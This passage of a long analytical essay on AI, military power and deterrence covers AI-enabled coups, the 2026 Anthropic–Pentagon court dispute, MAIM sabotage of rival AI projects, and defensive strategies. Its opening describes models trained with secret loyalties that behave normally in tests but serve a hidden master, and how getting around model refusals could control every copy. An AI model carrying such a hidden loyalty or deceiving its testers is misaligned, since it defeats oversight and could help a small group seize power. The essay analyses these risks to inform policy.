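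*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways this could lead to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could train a *secret loyalty* into a model, so that it behaved normally in tests but served its hidden master once the army and the ministries depended on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computer systems and design weapons that nobody else could match.

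A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose everyone who is asked to join a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others:

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real plotters recruit their friends, and soldiers copy one another, so the true figures would differ. But if AI lets ten people do the work of a thousand, a plot that was almost certain to fail becomes likely to stay secret.

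AI could also make the brake stronger. A developer can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and if the training works, every copy will refuse, whereas frightened soldiers often obey. But identical copies also share flaws, so anyone who can retrain the model or get around its refusals can control every copy at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend outside checks for secret loyalties, military AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no single person may direct enough of it to stage a coup.

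Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and armies still consist mostly of people. The danger will grow as machines replace soldiers, and a country doesn't have to be stronger than others to face it. Even in the small democracy, which could never dominate its neighbour, a few thousand armed drones under the president's sole command might be enough to subdue parliament.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

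In 2026 the US government tested how far an AI company could resist it. The facts, most of them undisputed, are set out in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers, such as permission for offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. For a long time this arrangement suited both sides, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

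In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 worsened the dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that an executive's questions about a sensitive operation made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.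 Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that he did not object to the use in question.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger to national security.

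Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

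Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It had to file two cases because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Later that month, Lin, who sits in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the Washington court refused to block those challenged there. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

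The final rulings also went opposite ways:

| | Lin, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
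| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

The rulings in the first row differ because the laws differ. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower law. In the second row, the courts disagreed about the evidence. Lin relied on the officials' words. Michael had complained in his four-page justification that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had publicly accused it of arrogance. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that this speech had not caused the exclusion.

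The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with a military operation. Lin found that once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not view it, change it or switch it off. The appeals court replied that Anthropic trains every new version and that the Pentagon can't use models that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because a supplier that can't switch off a deployed model can still decide what the next version will refuse to do, though the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

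For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

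### Who should set the limits

The government appeals to democratic authority, since voters elected the president and not Amodei. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a more practical objection on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had once proposed that the Pentagon telephone it in real time to request exceptions, which, if accurate, was a poor arrangement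 for a war.

Anthropic argues that the company that trained a model knows more than the buyer about how the model fails, and that a private company may decide what it sells. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A promise to do only what is lawful protects citizens poorly when the law is out of date and the officials making the promise also interpret the law.

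The government has a better claim than an AI company to set the limits, because the people who decide how a country uses force should answer to its voters. But Congress is elected too, and a law against AI-powered mass surveillance would be far more effective than a clause in one company's contract, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. The Pentagon can easily get round a contract's limits by switching suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

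The government's response to Anthropic's refusal is much harder to defend. Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She wrote that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Friedberg's account suggests why this matters beyond one company. If American companies helped to prevent a garrison state, they did so partly because they could refuse the government and stay in business.

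A supplier with too much control would also be dangerous, because a company that could switch off an army's AI or secretly redirect it could carry out the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Lin found that Anthropic lacked such control, which is reassuring, but it also means that Anthropic's two limits worked only as long as the Pentagon chose to honour them.

### Lower safety standards

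A race can also change how much danger a government will accept from its own weapons. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, examined *risk thresholds*, the levels of risk a society will tolerate from a technology. Engineers and regulators worked out such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War and still judge safety-critical and defence systems against them.

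No one has agreed on thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have therefore set their own. These groups cite an arms race and speculative threats to human survival to argue that the military must adopt AI quickly. They also replace established safety terms and methods with vaguer ones, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism". AI systems then face a weaker test than the military would set for other equipment, and the companies selling them, rather than public institutions, decide how many deaths are acceptable. Khlaaf and West think this harms democracy and also national security, because the military ends up with unreliable weapons.

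The Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sets out the established method. Engineers list each hazard, rate how severe and how likely it is, and reduce the risk where they can. A named official must then accept whatever risk remains, with more senior officials responsible for more serious risks. Engineers would struggle to rate how likely a hazard is for a language model used in crisis planning, because the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers to the same question.

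Nine months after the paper, Hegseth ranked the danger of delay above that of "imperfect alignment" without giving a figure for either, which closely fits the paper's argument. He could reply that a soldier may die waiting for a tool that is still in testing. That can be a good reason to accept a higher risk. But someone first has to estimate the risk and take responsibility for it, and appeals to the race tend to leave out that step.

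Khlaaf and West are less persuasive when they treat fears about very advanced AI mainly as a way to speed up adoption. Tegmark, for example, has these fears but opposes the race. The same fear can lead people to race or to stop, depending on whether they think their own side can handle the technology.

### What critics say about Palantir

Palantir accepts more of the government's case than Anthropic does, and many of Palantir's critics worry about how the government uses its software at home. In April 2025, after Palantir won the contract for deportation software, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, accused it of building the infrastructure of a police state. The next month, thirteen former employees published a letter accusing the company's leaders of abandoning its founding principles and helping to normalise authoritarianism.

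Other critics object to Palantir's political ideas. Its 22-point summary called some cultures "middling" and others harmful. A free society gives the same rights to citizens from every culture, so it is alarming that a company whose software helps officials decide whom to investigate or deport published this ranking. Palantir usually answers that it does not own or collect the data, that its customers decide what to do within the law, and that its software controls who can open a file and records who did. Those records are more thorough than any kept for paper files, but they protect citizens only if somebody independent reads them.

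The critics are right that if a supplier forbids no uses, only the law limits what its software is used for. Germany offers some evidence that the law can do this. In February 2023 its Constitutional Court ruled that police powers to analyse data in Hesse and Hamburg were too broad. The police in Hesse were already using a Palantir system. The state had to rewrite its law, and the police kept using the software under tighter rules.

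### Whether a careful group may seek a decisive lead

Anthropic asked the government to accept limits. Late in 2026, two influential writers argued about whether a careful AI company could trust itself with a decisive lead. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, began the exchange with *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop building it whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit.

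Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but expects it to fail and wants a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into safety. They release their system just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stopped years earlier, the others would reach extremely dangerous AI first. Mowshowitz rejects much of Alexander's essay, but he agrees that Plan A probably won't happen and that a fallback matters for that reason.

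Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He compared Plan C with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering post about winning the AI race. He wrote that Alexander's version was wise and regretful in tone, but that the two plans were "basically the exact same thing". Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first.

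Buterin took his main objection from Alexander himself. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander had distinguished *symmetric weapons*, which work equally well for good and bad people, from *asymmetric* ones, which work better for those who are right. Violence is symmetric, while honest debate is asymmetric because evidence is easier to find for true claims. Buterin thinks Plan C relies on a symmetric weapon, since a company or government with terrible aims could follow the same steps and feel just as justified. He added that most conflicts may be between two sides who both have good reasons to think they are right, so someone who shows opponents no mercy may be destroying something valuable.

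Alexander replied on X, in a post partly quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that he too favoured bargains that benefit everyone, which was why he had put a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He accepted Buterin's point that those companies might fail to pause. But he denied that his earlier essays committed him to Buterin's conclusion about what to do when someone has tried hard for a bargain and failed.

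This is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, because a person can prefer negotiation and still think about what to do if it fails. It is a weaker reply to the problem of self-trust. Alexander's plan depends on the careful companies really being careful, and staying that way when stopping would cost them billions or let a rival catch up. Every group that seeks a decisive lead believes it can be trusted with one, so outsiders can learn very little from that belief. They need something they can check, such as inspectors inside the company or a commitment to pause at a stated point.

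*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes an option between Plan C and stopping for good. A leading company would stop its most advanced training, move the staff who worked on it to alignment and product work, and resume if the other companies don't follow. Alexander's worry that careless companies will win applies much less to a pause that ends if they don't respond. Irving also thinks such a pause would be much easier to arrange than a coordinated one, because the company could define it to suit its own teams and existing work.

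The Pentagon dispute suggests another weakness in Plan C. The careful company may not keep control of what it builds. Hegseth threatened to take Claude without its limits when it was only a useful tool for planning and analysis. A government would have far stronger reasons to do that with a system about to surpass every rival. Trusting a company with a decisive lead therefore also means trusting the government that can give it orders, and that government's successors.

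### Conquest also ends freedom

A badly drafted surveillance law or an unfair procurement decision is a small loss compared with half a century of dictatorship, and citizens of a free country can still campaign to reverse it. Czechoslovakia was a democracy until the Munich agreement. When German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, Czechoslovaks could not challenge the German army in court. Apart from a restricted vote in 1946, they did not freely elect a parliament again until 1990.

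Free societies have also given up liberties in wartime and recovered them. During the Second World War, Britain conscripted men and women, censored the post, detained suspected enemy sympathisers without trial and postponed a general election for five years. Yet in July 1945, while Japan was still fighting, British voters removed Winston Churchill from office. The liberties were easier to recover because people had understood the measures as temporary. Hegseth expects the AI race to last for the foreseeable future, so emergency powers justified by the race would have no obvious end date.

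The danger of conquest also differs between countries. The small democracy faces it every day from a neighbour with ten times as many tanks. The United States has two oceans and a large nuclear arsenal, so a foreign army is unlikely to occupy Washington, though an enemy could still attack its power grid or coerce its allies. The United States has made dominance its policy, yet it has the least fear of conquest, and the countries that fear conquest most could never achieve dominance. Those exposed countries have an excellent reason to maintain forces that can make an invasion fail. The fear of conquest is a much weaker reason for any country to want forces that nobody can resist, because its own citizens could not resist them either.

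## Deterrence without superiority

A defender can make an invasion fail without having stronger forces than the invader. In the simplest version of deterrence by denial, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the expected losses. Suppose the larger neighbour values the small democracy's main port at 100 and expects to lose 20 in an attempt to take it. The defender then has to keep the neighbour's chance of success below 20 per cent. This is demanding, because it means being able to win four such wars out of five. But the defender fights on ground it has mined and measured in advance, and it only has to keep the neighbour out of the port, not defeat its whole army.

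The defender can also change the cost of the attack and the value of the prize. If it raises the cost to 40, the neighbour needs a 40 per cent chance of success. The neighbour needs the same chance if the defender instead halves the prize by preparing to wreck the port's cranes. Punishment adds a loss that the attacker suffers only if it fails. With the original prize and cost, and retaliation that would cost the neighbour another 100 after a failed attack, it needs a 60 per cent chance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula of this kind for nuclear first strikes.

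Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of these numbers. Ukraine's ability to resist did not deter Russia from invading in February 2022, because Russian leaders underestimated it and expected a quick victory. A defender therefore has to show enough of its defences to convince an attacker, without revealing where to aim. The calculation also assumes that an attacker loses nothing by staying at peace. A state that expects ruin if it waits may attack even when its odds of success are very poor.

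### Jervis's four situations

Whether a country can arm in this way without frightening its neighbours depends on the two conditions that Jervis combined in 1978:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | States can protect themselves only by threatening others, and striking first pays | New weapons still cause alarm, but moderate forces are enough, so all sides can be safe |
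| They look different | A peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys, but an aggressor can still win | Peaceful states can make themselves safe without alarming anyone |

Jervis called the top-left situation "doubly dangerous" and the bottom-right one "doubly stable".

Air defence comes closest to the bottom right, since a missile battery outside a city can't capture anything. But air defence can still help an attacker. Egypt's missile batteries protected its army when it crossed the Suez Canal in 1973, and a good enough shield against nuclear missiles would make a first strike less risky.

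Short-range drones belong in the top right. They have made it very hard to advance across open ground, but a drone that stops a tank can just as easily clear a trench for attacking infantry. Range partly distinguishes defensive drones from offensive ones, because a drone that flies 15 kilometres threatens far less than one that flies 1,500.

Cyber tools often favour the attacker, and their offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. An agency that breaks into a foreign network to learn what its owner is planning looks just like one preparing to shut the network down. AI could shift the balance towards either offence or defence. In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) list four contests that AI may change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

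Frontier models are the hardest to classify as offensive or defensive. The ability that helped Firefox's developers fix their browser would also help someone break into it, and an inspector could not tell from the model's parameters which use its owner intended. The use depends on who has access to the model and what they ask it to do. Which side gains the advantage may depend on whether attackers or defenders get the model first and how quickly defenders install their fixes.

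AI also blurs the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons for types that used to be easy to classify. An unmanned patrol boat may be confined to its own country's waters only by a few lines of software, which its owner could change overnight. Inspectors therefore can't be as sure of what the boat will be able to do next week as they can with a tank.

### Non-offensive defence

In the 1970s and 1980s, some West European researchers tried to design whole armies for the "doubly stable" situation, an approach that became known as *non-offensive defence*. NATO and the Soviet bloc faced each other in Germany with thousands of tanks, and each could see the other's as preparation for an invasion. The West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed replacing NATO's armoured divisions there with a network of small infantry units. Each unit would defend a patch of countryside it knew well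 with anti-tank missiles, supported by rockets fired from further back. The network would wear down an invader, could not invade anyone, and would have no concentration of troops large enough to justify a nuclear strike.

Lutz Unterseher and his colleagues thought static infantry alone would be too weak. They added small armoured units that would move around inside the infantry network like spiders in a web. These units would depend on the network for supplies and communications, so they could counter-attack at home but would fight badly abroad.

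Critics pointed out that an attacker would have less to lose when weighing whether to attack, because its own territory would be safe. It could mass its forces against one part of the network and risk only those forces. An army built this way would also struggle to retake lost ground or help a distant ally. This was a serious objection because West Germany depended on allies coming to its aid, and NATO never adopted the idea.

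The Soviet Union took a step towards deterrence without superiority in December 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units for assault river crossings. The choice of units mattered as much as the number of troops, because an army invading West Germany would have needed the tanks and the crossing units.

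### Ukraine's drone war

Ukraine's defence against Russia supports the case for denial without superiority. By 2025 small drones had made it deadly to drive a vehicle within several kilometres of the front. A "first-person-view" drone, which a pilot steers through a video headset, can destroy a tank worth millions of dollars while costing only a few hundred. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link, so both sides have added AI software that keeps some drones on target for the last stretch of flight. Russia had far more people and weapons, yet it captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

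Ukraine had almost no navy and did not control the Black Sea, but it kept Russia from controlling it. It used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Ukraine's western coast, and cargo ships resumed sailing from Odesa.

On land, however, the advantage of defence also helped Russia keep the territory it had taken. In the first weeks of the war, before either side had drones in such numbers, Russia seized much of the territory it holds. When Ukraine tried to retake it in 2023, its Western-supplied tanks stalled in Russian minefields. A small democracy that relies on denial therefore has to stop an invasion in the first days, with mines and drones already in place and crews who have practised with them.

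Drones have also helped attackers. In early 2025 Russian drone crews cut the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region and helped drive them out. Russia sent more than 800 long-range drones and decoys against Ukraine in one night that September. Ukraine decided it could not rely on defence alone and struck refineries and airfields deep inside Russia.

An attack in June 2025 poses the most worrying problem for non-offensive defence. Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in trucks, parked the trucks near Russian air bases, including one in Siberia, and launched the drones at the aircraft there. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft. Several were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Short-range drones look harmless from across a border, but carrying them by truck let Ukraine strike targets at missile range.

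### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Mines and drones can protect a port, but they can't stop a rival from gaining a lead in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to deter that with threats of sabotage. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

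Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states spy on each other's AI projects. The clearest trigger for action is an *intelligence recursion*, in which large numbers of AIs do AI research without people. A state that sees a rival approaching this point first covertly sabotages the rival's training runs, then openly attacks its computers, and may eventually bomb its data centres or power plants. If each side expects the other to do this, both should be deterred from bidding for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that fear would lead states to behave this way anyway. It proposes making the standoff safer by agreeing the steps of escalation in advance, leaving data centres exposed to sabotage, and eventually having states inspect each other's projects.

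Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War was kept stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but think it unimportant. They argue that MAIM can work without retaliation, and even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because the deterrent is the expectation that the project will fail.

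This makes MAIM a form of denial, so it depends on how well sabotage works. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that sabotage would only cause delay. If an intruder corrupts a training run, the developer can restore an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

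MIRI concludes that a government hoping to win lasting dominance would accept such delays, so its rival would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more dangerous. But delay can matter a great deal, because a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead the leader is. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the lead disappears, at least until the leader sabotages its rival in return. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state forced to protect its project has less to spend on research, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

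A bigger weakness is that it is unclear what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI research has no equivalent, since companies hand over more of the work to AI with each new model. MIRI warns that a state could approach a red line in steps too small to justify a response, and that a full intelligence recursion might leave too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such a recursion to take months or years. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, because nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response.

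The power grid example is less helpful for AI because an attacker knows when it is shutting down a grid and can stay well away from even a vague red line. An AI company could cross a Chinese red line by making its research more efficient, without meaning to threaten anyone.

### Riding out the race

In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack survives it and can still retaliate. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to how the United States should prepare for AGI. It proposes making American AI companies and infrastructure harder to cripple, and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AGI race goes and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

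A rival has less reason to attack American data centres if it cannot gain much by doing so, and a United States that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to start a war to prevent one. According to the unsigned review *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the plan would spread out and duplicate AI infrastructure and create one body to track rivals' AI and another to speed up countermeasures.

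Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also invest in intelligence, keep up with the other's progress and, most importantly, build a society that can withstand AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be stronger in some fields than in others, so neither side could gain lasting supremacy at any single moment.

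The unsigned review fairly objects that an AI able to improve itself very quickly might produce an advantage that nobody could withstand. It also questions whether the strategy would be cheap, since spreading out data centres takes money and engineers' time. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) answers the second point by treating resilience as part of competing well rather than a distraction from it.

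Rideout also conflicts with MAIM over whether to protect data centres. MAIM depends on them staying vulnerable to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja would take heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent. Such protection could reasonably be read as either defensive or hostile, because a state preparing to survive an attack and a state preparing to race for dominance would both bury their computers and guard them closely. This is Jervis's problem of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones, applied to data centres.

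### Drexler's verifiable defence

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI could remove that problem by designing and helping to build enormous numbers of defensive weapons, with limits that a rival could check. Inspectors would use *structured transparency*, methods that confirm one fact while keeping others secret. For example, they might confirm that an interceptor cannot fly beyond its owner's border, but not learn how it finds its target. Drexler wants to move states from the most dangerous of Jervis's situations to the most stable by redirecting the arms industry towards defence, so its companies and engineers would keep their work.

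Drexler illustrates the choice with approximate payoffs. If both sides choose verified defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble between gaining 100 and losing 100. He thinks well-informed states that trusted each other would cooperate, and that states fail to do so mainly because they don't believe stable defence is possible.

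By Drexler's numbers, trust is also not enough. A state that is sure of its rival's cooperation gets 100 by secretly cheating and only 95 by keeping its word, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection can remove this incentive to cheat. Suppose cheating that is caught in time leads back to an arms race, which is worth zero on average because each side has an even chance of winning. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 5 per cent. Drexler concedes that the small difference between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If a government values domination at 200, inspectors need to catch cheating at least 70 per cent of the time.

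Drexler would try to persuade a reluctant rival more with warnings than with threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to do something harmful to oneself, which one might prefer not to do when the time comes. A warning describes what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger of an arms race that neither side can predict. Such warnings are less provocative than MAIM's escalating sabotage.

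Drexler offers much less detail about the weapons themselves. He writes that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but an attacker's AI might be equally capable. His example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop engineered pandemics. He admits that power on that scale has dystopian possibilities, and a free society would have to control it as carefully as any weapon.

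### A rival months from a decisive lead

Suppose Beijing learns that an American project is six months from a lead that would let Washington disarm it. (Such a lead may never be possible, but Beijing has to act on what it believes.) If it considers subjugation and nuclear war equally bad, sabotage is worth the risk when the reduction in the chance of subjugation is greater than the added chance of nuclear war. The reduction is the chance that the American lead would mean subjugation, multiplied by the chance that sabotage would stop the project. With invented numbers:

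| What Beijing sees | Chance the lead means subjugation | Chance sabotage works | Reduction in that danger | Added chance of nuclear war | Sabotage worth the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial research | 10% | 60% | 6% | 10% | No |
| Clear signs of a runaway lead | 60% | 60% | 36% | 10% | Yes |
| The same signs, but dispersed and protected data centres | 60% | 10% | 6% | 10% | No |
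| The same signs, and only missiles would work | 60% | 60% | 36% | 40% | No |

**Whether the threat is credible.** Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for deterrence into three steps. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence would succeed. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 per cent and lowering each gives 15, so the result depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. A one-in-four chance is a weak basis for a country's safety, but it is high enough to worry anyone planning to race.

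Cyberattacks are the most believable threat because states already carry them out. Missile strikes are less believable, since Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that the other side's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

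Large data centres would be fairly easy for Beijing to find. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, enough to be noticeable on a power grid. But a state could generate that much electricity in secret, since some aircraft carriers' reactors produce as much. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding computers under the sea and finds that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

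Finding the building also reveals little about what the AI inside can do. Even METR, with Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate how fast the company's models were improving. A foreign spy agency would usually know less, although one well-placed employee could reveal more to it than any satellite image. MIRI points out that MAIM's answer is partly circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but need inspections to know when to make the threat.

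**Whether sabotage could start a war.** Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which also show the risk of escalation. Sabotage of the programme began with Stuxnet, assassins later killed Iranian nuclear scientists, and American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, eight months before the current war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other precedents in Nazi Germany and North Korea. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to strike back with, and North Korea built its bomb despite efforts to stop it.

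Protecting AI projects against cyberattack could make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. China built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and American officers watching one approach a data centre in Texas could not be sure whether it carried one. A Chinese government unwilling to take that risk might instead put pressure on Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

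The United States could try to deter sabotage too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a deterrence strategy a significant gap and suggests responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties. These might discourage theft, but they would do little to restrain a government that expected to lose control of its country.

Drexler's plan would probably come too late in this case. Six months is very little time to design, build and inspect a new kind of defence, and the AI that could speed up the work might be the same AI that Beijing fears. Washington could still use the time to offer limits that Beijing could check. This might help because, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains, a rival may be tempted to start a preventive war if it fears that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten its survival. Evidence that the United States would not do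 so therefore lowers the figure in the table's first column.

Rideout is more robust than sabotage because it doesn't require Beijing to know exactly how close the American project is to succeeding. China could send more missile submarines to sea, move its mobile launchers and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. These steps would alarm Washington, but none involves an attack, and all would still be useful if China's intelligence were wrong. They would fail if the American lead in AI made it possible to defeat every protected launcher at once. But in that case China's alternative would be sabotage, which would have to stop the most capable AI project in the world, probably more than once, without starting the war China was trying to avoid.

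The small democracy has no missile submarines and could not sabotage a superpower's data centres for long. If a superpower gained a decisive lead in AI, the democracy would depend on an ally's nuclear weapons surviving an attack.

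## Security through agreement with rivals

Much of the danger in a crisis between Washington and Beijing would come from each side guessing what the other had built. Rivals can replace some of this guessing with agreed limits and inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did this several times during the Cold War, while aiming thousands of nuclear warheads at each other.

### Common and cooperative security

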